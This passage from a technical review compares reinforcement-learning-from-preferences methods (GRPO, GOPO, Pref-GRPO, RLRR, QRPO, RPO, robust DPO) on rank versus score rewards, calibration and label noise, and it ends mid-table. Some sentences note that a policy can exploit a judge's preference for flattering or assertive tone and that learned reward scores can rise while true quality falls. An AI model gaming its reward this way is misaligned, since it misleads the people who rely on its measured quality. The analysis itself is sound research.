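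Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on language tasks, also using the same reward models for both. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with 8 responses to each prompt. GPT-5 compared the two methods' answers after equal numbers of training steps on five criteria, including correctness and verbosity, and the majority decided the winner. With the largest model, GOPO won 52–61% of comparisons on summaries and 46–59% on chat, depending on the training step and the randomness of sampling. With the two smaller models, it won 49–58% at the end of training.

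GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and its answers at that point did about as well as the final GRPO model's.

Some of this speed may come from larger advantages. Choi and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the mean square of GOPO's gradient noise is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

times GRPO's. For a group of 8 this is 1.71, which makes the noise about 31% larger. The same factor enlarges the useful part of the gradient relative to normalised ranks. An optimiser such as Adam would cancel much of a uniform increase, but the KL penalty would still count for less. GOPO's policies did move away from the reference model faster, so a comparison at equal steps compares policies that have moved different distances. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31, or shrinking GOPO's to the same average size, would separate the effect of ranking from the effect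 of scale.

Group Preference Reward Shaping shrinks the advantages instead, to less than a third of GRPO's in a group of 8. Zhu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with reward models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They report that GRPO's win rate depended heavily on the reward model's size, while their method performed consistently. Using ranks would help if the weaker reward models produced more extreme scores. Smaller advantages would also make the KL penalty relatively stronger, which would limit the damage from a bad reward model. But GOPO and Group Preference Reward Shaping change the scale in opposite directions and both have reported gains, so larger steps alone can't explain both results.

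Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited samples and no penalty for moving away from the reference model, each update produces a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time. The theorem uses the reward model to determine wins, so the reward model's fixed errors remain. The guarantee also gives no reason to prefer ranks to scores. In this setting, the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that increases with its reward. Any reward that rises with the score, including the score itself, therefore moves probability towards higher-scoring responses and gives the same guarantee.

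### Does it help to see the responses together?

Gains were much larger when researchers replaced the reward model with one that sees several responses at once. Niu and colleagues trained a language model, which they call a Ranking Reward Model, to read four responses and output their order. Using it raised the WritingBench result to 81.33, compared with 74.71 for the best result from ranking responses by separate scores. In Pref-GRPO, Wang and colleagues used UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two images, and raised the UniGenBench result to 69.46, compared with 64.32 for win rates from UnifiedReward's scores.

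In the image experiment, using only the order of the scores added 0.70 points over score-based training, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14. On GenEval, the same two changes added 0.85 and 2.40. Most of the measured improvement came with the new judge, although Wang and colleagues call the relative objective the key stabilising factor.

Neither study shows that seeing the responses together caused the improvement. UnifiedReward-Think is a different model from UnifiedReward, and it might also have been better at scoring responses separately. The Ranking Reward Model for writing had its own training data, which Niu and colleagues built by generating ranked answers with models of different sizes. They didn't train a model on the same data to score answers one at a time, which would have been the most useful comparison.

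A test without reinforcement learning suggests that the ranker was simply a better judge of these answers. Niu and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B write eight answers to each writing task, then used either the ranker or the Skywork reward model to pick the best. The size of the score gaps doesn't affect this choice, and the ranker consistently picked better answers. But the WritingBench critic used to measure quality is itself a model, so a ranker that happens to favor the same kinds of answers would also do well.

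The graders' reliability is better documented for images. Five people checked 400 combinations of a prompt, an image and a required feature, and Gemini agreed with their majority 83% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that a reward model trained on comparisons looked better when people judged the results by comparing answers. Pref-GRPO also trains on comparisons, but it did well on UniGenBench's yes-or-no questions, which avoid this possible source of bias.

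Wang and colleagues also tested Pref-GRPO's tolerance for random error by reversing each verdict with 10% probability. The result fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the 63.62 for training on UnifiedReward's scores. The small drop is consistent with errors averaging out, since each image's reward combines seven verdicts and new errors occur in every group. The test doesn't cover a judge that repeatedly makes the same mistake, such as preferring oversaturated colours.

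### How much does ranking add in mathematics?

Ranking serves a different purpose in mathematics, where a checker already supplies reliable rewards but may give every answer in a group the same one. Niu and colleagues found that the share of prompts with both right and wrong answers fell below 40% late in GRPO training. RLRR also ranks answers in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, so every group can produce an update.

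The hybrid reward is

$$s_i^{\text{rule}} + \tau\tanh\Big(\frac{k_{\max}}{k_i}-1\Big),$$

where $s_i^{\text{rule}}$ is the correctness score and $\tau = 0.1$. The bonus can't exceed 0.1, so a wrong answer can't earn more than a correct one. The ranking puts correct answers first and favours shorter ones among them, in steps of 2,048 tokens. The trained ranker decides the order within each step.

With RLRR's hybrid reward, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 65.9 on eight mathematics tests, compared with 62.9 for GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.4, compared with 53.4. Both RLRR models also wrote shorter answers. The gains were larger on logic puzzles, from 54.3 to 64.8 for the larger model and from 12.5 to 24.8 for the smaller one.

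Two control experiments suggest that judging the quality of correct answers contributed only a little. In the first, Niu and colleagues kept correct answers ahead of wrong ones but shuffled the answers within each set.

| Training method | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.3 |
| Correct answers first, otherwise random order | 37.5 |
| Correct answers first, trained ranker | 38.0 |

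Random order achieved 1.2 points of the 1.7-point gain, and on one of the four tests it scored slightly higher than the trained ranker. The remaining 0.5 points may be due to chance.

Random order can help because RLRR also limits some advantages. If all eight answers are correct, their hybrid rewards differ only by the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges those differences, so the top answer gets an advantage of about 1.1 and the bottom one about −1.6, whatever the value of $\tau$. The same effect let a tiny bonus dominate training in Wang's household simulation. To avoid discouraging correct answers, RLRR raises any advantage below −0.001 to −0.001 if the answer is correct. It also lowers any advantage above 0.001 to 0.001 if the answer is wrong.

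This rule gives tied groups a useful signal even when the order is random. Each answer gets an average advantage of about +0.45 in a group of eight correct answers and about −0.45 in a group of eight wrong ones, so updates from both kinds of group make correct answers more likely. Without the rule, the advantages from random ranks in these groups would average to zero, as Wei and colleagues' added noise did. The rule in effect restores an absolute reward, because a correct answer gains even when every other answer in the group is also correct. Niu and colleagues don't say whether the random-order test used this rule, so it is only a possible explanation of the result.

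The second control varied the number of answers per question, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Group size | GRPO | RLRR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.1 | 54.5 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 55.3 |
| 16 | 55.4 | 55.4 |

GRPO caught up with RLRR at a group size of 16. Niu and colleagues explain that larger groups are less likely to be all correct or all wrong, so GRPO can learn from more of them. RLRR helps here mainly by getting more from small groups. Ranking may still take less compute, since doubling the group size doubles the number of long answers the policy has to write.

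Another experiment removed parts of the ranking. The average on six tests fell from 47.1 to 45.7 without the rule that correct answers come first, but was 47.2 without the preference for shorter answers. The part of the ranking that mattered most for accuracy was therefore the correctness check, which GRPO already had.

### What comparisons cost

A group of $G$ responses contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of comparisons needed to cover every pair grows with the square of the group size. Eight responses need 28 comparisons and 64 need 2,016. The judge also has to process each response $G-1$ times, which takes more compute when the responses are long.

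Wang and colleagues measured how much time reward calculation added to each training step, with four groups per step and four graphics processors (GPUs) running the reward model.

| Images per group | Separate scores | Comparisons of every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 requests, 3 seconds | 112 requests, 7 seconds |
| 12 | not reported | 264 requests, 14 seconds |
| 16 | 64 requests, 5 seconds | 480 requests, 22 seconds |

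The time grew more slowly than the number of requests because the processors handled many at once. An extra 4 seconds per step may be acceptable when generating the images takes much longer, but the number of requests still grows quadratically, even when they run in parallel.

Ranking several answers in one pass takes less compute than scoring each one separately. Niu and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps took 72.8 GPU hours with a rule-based checker, 79.1 with their ranker and 85.5 with a reward model that scored answers individually. But the ranker handles only four answers at a time, so it splits a group of eight into two lists and never compares answers from different lists. If the four best answers land in the same list, the fourth best ranks last in that list, while the fifth best ranks first in the other.

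Relative rewards also make progress harder to monitor. Without ties, the win rates within a group average one half whether the policy is improving or getting worse. Developers therefore need a separate measure, such as comparisons with a fixed set of older answers.

Judges make errors of their own. Some tend to prefer whichever response they see first, so Choi and colleagues randomised the order in their GPT-5 evaluation. In training, this position bias can decide the result when two images are nearly equal in quality. If a judge always chose the first of two images and the program always showed the lower-numbered one first, the eight images in a group would win 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. GRPO would turn these meaningless win rates into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

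The policy can't exploit this bias, because an image's number doesn't depend on its content. The errors therefore act as noise, and randomising the order of each pair keeps one image from getting all the undeserved wins. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of the bias but doubles the number of requests. The number of requests in Pref-GRPO's timing test implies that it judged each pair only once.

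A bias towards certain content is more dangerous, because the policy can produce more of that content. For example, an assertive or flattering tone swayed Tripathi and colleagues' AI judges more often when they compared answers than when they scored them separately. Showing each pair in both orders wouldn't remove this bias, because the judge would prefer the assertive answer in either position.

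## What is lost when the size of a score is discarded?

Ranking responses protects training from misleading gaps between scores, but it also removes meaningful ones. For example, if one group of four responses is scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another is scored 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 4, order-based methods give both groups the same advantages because the order is the same. After GRPO's normalisation, these are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

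Suppose the responses in the second group answer a medical question. The response scored 4 gives a safe dose and the other three give dangerous ones. Ranking makes the response scored 1.02 more likely, although it is almost as bad as the worst. It also places that response 1.79 above the worst and 0.89 below the safe one, even though its score is 149 times as far from the safe response's score as from the worst. Normalising the scores instead gives −0.59, −0.58, −0.57 and 1.73, which makes all three dangerous responses less likely by about the same amount.

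### The case for keeping the size

Comparisons can favour a policy that is usually a little better and occasionally terrible. If one policy always scores 5, and another scores 5.1 nine times in ten and −20 one time in ten, the second wins 90% of comparisons even though its average score is 2.59.

Training on ranks alone also gives a prompt whose responses have nearly equal scores the same weight as one whose scores differ widely, although the model has more to gain from the second.

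The level of the scores can show that a whole group of responses is bad. If the responses to one prompt score 1 to 4 out of 10 and the responses to another score 7 to 10, both groups get the same ranks, and training on those ranks makes the best response in the bad group more likely. This matters less when the current policy wrote the responses, because subtracting a baseline from their scores doesn't change the expected update. But it does change the expected update when the responses come from a stored dataset. The level also matters when developers use scores to choose which responses to train on.

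### Why a single stored response is hard to learn from

DPO, which trains on stored comparisons, is simpler to run than PPO or GRPO because the policy doesn't have to write new responses during training. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, set out to do the same with absolute rewards. They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

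$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If developers knew $Z(x)$, they could take one stored response, compute the left side and train the policy until the right side matched it. But $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Developers can estimate it by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over sampled responses, though rare high scores dominate that average. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the average depends mostly on responses about 10 standard deviations above the mean. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would require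 around $10^{40}$ samples.

Using pairs of responses to the same prompt avoids the problem, because $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. DPO then uses only which response was preferred, whereas REBEL, a related method, fits the size of the difference between their rewards.

### Replacing the score with a quantile

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) replaces each score with the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher:

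$$q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big].$$

Whatever the original scores looked like, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided that ties are rare. The constant is then the same for every prompt:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the earlier equation:

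$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(q(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,200 and $\beta\log Z$ is about 0.77. A response at the 95th percentile should therefore become about 6 times as likely as under the reference model, and one at the median about 15 times less likely. Only the top 23% of the reference model's responses should become more likely. If both responses in a stored pair are in that top group, QRPO can make both more likely, whereas DPO only widens the gap between them and may make both less likely.

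The quantile itself has to be estimated. Matrenok and colleagues had the reference model write 1 to 20 responses to each prompt before training and counted how many scored no higher than the training response.

### QRPO against DPO, REBEL and SimPO

They trained 225 models with each method, varying the starting model, the data and the settings, and chose the best using separate validation prompts. SimPO, one of the methods compared, is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. The reward model ArmoRM scored responses for QRPO and REBEL and labelled the pairs for DPO and SimPO. The chat rows show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval. The last row shows the average share of LeetCode tests that the model's programs passed.

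| Starting model and task | Before | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air prompts | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback prompts | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air prompts | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback prompts | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 20.9 | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

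QRPO came first or tied for first in every row, though often by a small margin. Without the length adjustment, its win rate for Llama on UltraFeedback was 65.6%, almost 16 points higher than the adjusted figure. The gap was smaller for every other method, which suggests that QRPO's answers in that setting were unusually long. However, Matrenok and colleagues found that for the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, QRPO and REBEL favoured longer answers less than DPO and SimPO did.

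These results give little evidence that using the size of a score helps. REBEL and DPO both learn from pairs, but only REBEL uses the size of the gap. It did worse than DPO in four of the five rows and only 0.1 points better in the other. On LeetCode, where the size of the reward has a clear meaning because it is the share of tests passed, REBEL trailed DPO by 4 points. QRPO's lead there may come from learning from single responses instead of pairs.

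QRPO's best chat runs also used very coarse quantiles. On Magpie-Air it used one reference response per prompt, so the estimated quantile was 1 if the training response scored at least as high and 0 otherwise. On UltraFeedback it used three, which allows four values. More reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference model, but hardly at all when a stronger model had written them.

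Matrenok and colleagues argue that absolute targets keep training stable because they move probability towards good responses and prevent it from drifting to untested ones. But their best chat results came at $\beta = 0.0003$, where only responses above roughly the 99.8th percentile should become more likely. With such small values, most training responses became less likely, and any improvement depended on the policy generalising well to responses outside the dataset. They report that models trained this way improved quickly and later got sharply worse, and they advise against training this way for models that have to do many tasks.

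### How absolute is a quantile?

A quantile is strictly a relative reward because it depends on the reference model's responses. It resembles Preference as Reward (PAR), but PAR varies with the margin.

The quantile still measures responses against a fixed standard for each prompt, because the reference responses don't change during training. Four poor responses can therefore all get low quantiles, and training can make all four less likely, whereas ranking them against each other would always put one first.

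Quantile rewards discard the size of the gaps between scores. If the reference responses score 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 4, a new response gets a quantile of 0.75 whether it scores 1.03 or 3.9. Quantiles also discard how good the responses to one prompt are compared with those to another. If all the reference model's answers to a medical question are dangerous, the least dangerous still gets a quantile near 1. And once the policy's responses outscore nearly every reference response, their quantiles are all close to 1 and no longer distinguish good responses from excellent ones. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference model when that happens.

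Developers can apply a further function to the quantile and still compute $Z$. For example, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function would turn the quantiles into normally distributed rewards. That spreads out the extremes, but it gives every prompt the same spread, so it doesn't recover which prompts originally had wide gaps between scores.

### Matching the size of the gap

Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) keeps the gap. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, train the policy so that

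$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \quad\text{matches}\quad \eta\,\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale of the reward. One version penalises the squared difference between the two sides. Another turns each side into a Bradley-Terry probability and penalises the KL divergence between them.

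The framework includes several existing methods as special cases. DPO is the probability version with an infinite reward gap, so it keeps pushing the responses apart however close they are in quality. IPO, a variant of DPO, uses the squared version with the same finite gap for every pair. RLOO is the squared version applied to responses the policy has just generated.

With $\eta = 1$, DPO starts with a push of 0.5 on every pair, while RPO's probability version starts with 0.0025 for a reward gap of 0.01 and 0.45 for a gap of 3. For larger groups, this version replaces the two probabilities with a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that sum to one. Each response's weight is its share under the reward minus its share under the policy. The table compares these weights at the start of training with GRPO's advantages.

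| Scores | GRPO on ranks | GRPO on scores | RPO, probability version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.22, −0.16, −0.01, 0.39 |
| 1, 1.01, 1.02, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.59, −0.58, −0.57, 1.73 | −0.21, −0.21, −0.21, 0.62 |
| 0.700, 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.0004, −0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0004 |

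RPO distinguishes all three groups. It makes almost no update for the near tie, and no weight can exceed 1, however extreme a score is. Prompt offsets also cancel, but the result depends on the scale of the scores. If a reward model's gaps are three times too wide, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the top response's share under the reward rises from 0.64 to 0.95, even though the ranks are the same.

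### What the RPO comparisons found

Sun and colleagues treated the scores of a 340-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the true measure of quality. They trained fine-tuned Llama 3 models further and measured how often the trained model's answers scored higher than the starting model's. The offline methods learned from stored pairs of responses, while the online methods sampled four new responses to each prompt.

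| Method | Reward used | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | order only | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, probability version, offline | true scores | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, squared version, offline | true scores | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| RLOO, online | true scores | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| RPO, probability version, online | true scores | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RLOO, online | learned scores | 57.3% | 52.6% |
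| RPO, probability version, online | learned scores | 57.3% | 52.9% |

In offline training, adding the exact size of the score gap gave no improvement over DPO, even though the scores were correct by construction. Each pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and a random one, which probably left few near ties, so the test may understate how much knowing the size helps. The squared version did clearly worse. It trains the model to match the full size of wide gaps, whereas the probability version treats most of them as near-certain wins.

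In online training, the probability version beat RLOO, by a wide margin for the larger model. Its reward rose faster and its policy moved away from the reference model more slowly. It stayed stable in every run, while RLOO's training became unstable partway through. Both methods use score size, so the difference between them is how strongly a wide score gap can affect an update. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model come from one run per method.

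The lead disappeared when Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the preference pairs and used its scores instead. Both online methods then barely improved on the starting model, while DPO, which learned directly from pairs labelled by the same judge, did far better. The learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's fell, so the size of a score helped, if at all, only when the scores were accurate.

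### Calibration within a prompt

A reward model is calibrated within a prompt if its score gaps correctly predict how often people prefer one response to another. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this, since multiplying all of a calibrated model's scores by 10 keeps the ranking the same but makes its predicted probabilities too extreme. Bradley-Terry training encourages calibration only through the mix of labels on similar pairs. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) points out that the loss treats all pairs alike, whether the responses are close in quality or far apart.

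Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, compare the average predicted probability in each bin with the actual frequency, and average the differences. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured this error for reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. This relationship was weakest for mathematics and for precise instructions, where one small error can make a response entirely wrong. The paper does not determine how poor calibration affects a policy trained on the scores.

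*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the original RewardBench when models sort responses into bad, normal and good. The baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, had an accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7%. The paper's best model had an accuracy of 90.9% and a calibration error of 5.2%.

Such benchmarks test whether a wide gap between scores means that the reward model is probably right, not whether it means that one response is much better. A model that always picks the correct response is calibrated only if it always gives that response a probability near 1, even when the other response is almost as good.

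Multiplying score gaps by a constant fitted on labelled pairs is a simple way to correct gaps that are uniformly too wide or too narrow. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this to turn score gaps into probabilities. One constant can't correct gaps that are too wide only on some prompts, and such variation seems common. For each of 10 prompts, *InfAlign* (2024) plotted a reward model's scores for 100 responses against their ranks, and the shape of the curve differed between prompts.

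Rescaling also doesn't help when the reward model prefers the wrong answer. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model to be trained favoured the correct answer by 5.5 on its own implicit scale. Choosing training pairs by how far the two models disagree would give this pair a value of 11.7, nearly seven times the average. Huang and colleagues instead subtract the absolute sizes of the two gaps, which gives 0.7 and leaves the pair out. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels more often on pairs chosen this way.

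### Calibration across prompts

If training uses score gaps from many prompts, a gap of 1 has to mean the same thing on each prompt. If developers also use the scores themselves, for instance to keep only responses above a threshold, the scores have to be comparable across prompts.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested the score levels of six open reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses. Differences between prompts accounted for between 34% and 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but about 0% of the variation in human ratings of the same responses. Much of the difference in the models' score levels between prompts therefore did not reflect human judgements.

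The prompt level of a reward model's scores was still useful on an older dataset, HelpSteer, where 26% of the variation in human ratings lay between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% that each reward model scored highest. These responses had average helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score on separate reference responses before selection lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for a model trained only on comparisons, so its prompt levels were informative even though its training loss didn't determine them.

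Training on ratings can improve the levels of a model's scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models to predict ratings, with and without the part of the loss that fits each prompt's average. At 1.7 billion parameters, including that part raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points. The model trained without it was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so choosing a model by its accuracy within prompts would have meant selecting lower-rated responses.

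*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can agree well with the true scores overall but still choose poorly between responses to the same prompt. The overall agreement may arise because both sets of scores are higher on easy prompts.

Another way to relate the levels to each other is to have people compare responses to different prompts. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that this assumes all the judgements reflect a single scale of value, which may not be true if a small change in the prompt greatly changes what counts as a good response.

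Better score levels have not yet produced a better policy. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data filtered either by raw scores or by scores with each prompt's average subtracted, and detected no difference between the resulting models.

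## Can training allow for unreliable labels and scores?

Rescaling and ranking change how training uses a reward model's scores, but treat every label and score as equally reliable. Other methods estimate which ones are unreliable, then correct the labels, change the loss so that errors cancel out, or lower uncertain scores.

### Finding bad labels by a vote

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF comparisons, changing only the order of the data. They defined a pair's preference strength as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, averaged over the ten models. The strength was 9.16 for a pair in which the preferred answer refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected answer offered one. It was 0.003 for two similar replies to someone who wanted a running routine.

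The strength was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models' average preference contradicted a label they had been trained on. Revel and colleagues found a similar rate, 26%, for a single reward model on the same dataset.

To check the vote, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest strength. The vote therefore picks out labels that GPT-4 also disagrees with, although GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases.

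Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation labels, and those trained on the next two did no better than guessing. Reversing the labels in the two weakest tenths made those data useful. The strongest tenth did not give the best result, because the training loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned superficial patterns.

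### What correcting and smoothing do to the gaps

Reversing a label makes sense if the labeller made a mistake, but if people really disagree, it removes the minority's view. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the dataset contains many similar pairs with one label each. The vote will match the majority, and reversing the other 40% of labels makes the data look unanimous. The best-fitting gap between the two scores then grows from 0.41 without limit.

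Label smoothing is more cautious. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-\alpha$, so for a score gap $\delta$ in favour of the labelled answer the loss is

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\delta) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\delta).$$

The derivative of the smoothed loss with respect to the gap $\delta$ is $\sigma(\delta) - (1-\alpha)$, which is zero when $\delta = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, training stops widening the gap at 2.2 even if every label agrees. Smoothing therefore prevents the endless growth that Niu and colleagues describe. It also helped on the strongest pairs, where it kept the training loss from falling to zero.

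However, smoothing adds to the effect of random errors rather than undoing it. Averaged over many labels, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ changes the fitted gap as much as reversing one label in ten. Such reversals shrink a true gap of 2 to 1.4, and smoothing the noisy labels shrinks it further to 1.1.

Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive margin, which requires a wider gap between the reward model's scores on pairs with greater preference strength. Their printed formula puts the margin outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on the gradient, so they presumably put it inside in their experiments.

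### Does cleaning the labels steady PPO?

Wang and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty so that the penalty wouldn't hide differences between the reward models. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point rose rapidly late in training and fluctuated sharply. The perplexity of its answers, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, fluctuated too. Adding only the adaptive margin didn't prevent this. With the three reward models trained with suspect labels reversed or smoothed, the KL divergence rose steadily and perplexity stayed fairly stable.

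This is some of the most direct evidence that label errors contribute to instability as well as to a wrong target. Part of the difference may come from scale, since the reward models had different score ranges and wider gaps between scores produce larger PPO updates. Repeating the runs with all the scores on one scale would separate the effect of label errors from the effect of scale.

GPT-4 Turbo judged the final policies. The new reward models led to clearly better answers to harmful prompts, but improved helpfulness less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmlessness labels may have been noisier, or that the two aims conflict. No humans checked the corrected labels or the final answers, so if the GPT-4 models share a preference with the ten voters, that preference would look like an improvement at both stages.

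### Why label noise still reaches DPO

DPO trains the policy on stored comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities supply an implicit score gap between the two responses,

$$h = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

and training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(h)$.

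This avoids the noise from sampling and scoring responses, but not the noise in the labels. Each label pushes the policy directly towards one response and away from the other. At the start $h$ is zero for every pair, so a wrong label pushes with the same weight as a correct one, 0.5. If 20% of labels are wrong, the average push towards the better response falls from 0.5 to 0.3. More passes through the data don't help, because the same labels are wrong each time.

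### A loss that cancels random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this when every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. Let $L$ be the DPO loss for the true label and $L'$ the loss for the reversed one. The training program sees only the recorded label, so it combines the loss for that label, with weight $a$, and the loss for its reverse, with weight $b$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is right and the combined loss is $aL + bL'$. Otherwise it is $aL' + bL$. The average is

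$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]L + \big[(1-\varepsilon)b + \varepsilon a\big]L'.$$

To recover the clean loss, the first bracket must equal 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives

$$a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad b = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With a flip rate of 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. A correct label contributes $1.33L - 0.33L'$ and a flipped one contributes $1.33L' - 0.33L$. Their average, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is exactly $L$.

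The same correction works for training a reward model. The table compares it with ordinary DPO and with conservative DPO, which applies label smoothing to the policy. The comparison is for a case where careful labels would give a gap of 2, 20% of labels are flipped, and there are many labels for similar pairs.

| Loss | Push from each label at the start | Average push towards the better answer | Gap where training settles |
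|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Robust DPO | 0.83 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

Robust DPO restores both the average push and the final gap, but a flipped label now pushes the policy the wrong way with a weight of 0.83 instead of 0.50. The variance of the loss shows the same cost. Since $L - L' = -h$, flips give the ordinary loss a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)h^2$ and the corrected loss a variance of

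$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,h^2.$$

Dividing the loss by $1-2\varepsilon$ multiplies its variance by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Chowdhury and colleagues give a limit on the variance that holds at any flip rate, but it applies to the loss before this division. The undivided loss has the same minimum, but its useful part shrinks towards zero as the flip rate approaches one half. By their theory, training therefore needs more data than it would with clean labels, by about the same factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 at 0.4.

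The negative weight also creates a risk that ordinary DPO doesn't have. As the policy becomes certain of a label, DPO's push fades to zero, but robust DPO's never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.33 here. If each pair has one label and the network is flexible enough to fit every pair separately, the corrected loss has no minimum, and training keeps widening every gap, including those based on wrong labels. The theory avoids this by limiting the size of the parameters. In practice, developers would have to stop training early or add a similar limit.

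### How well does robust DPO work?

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could start with clean labels and flip 40% of them. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was as follows.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
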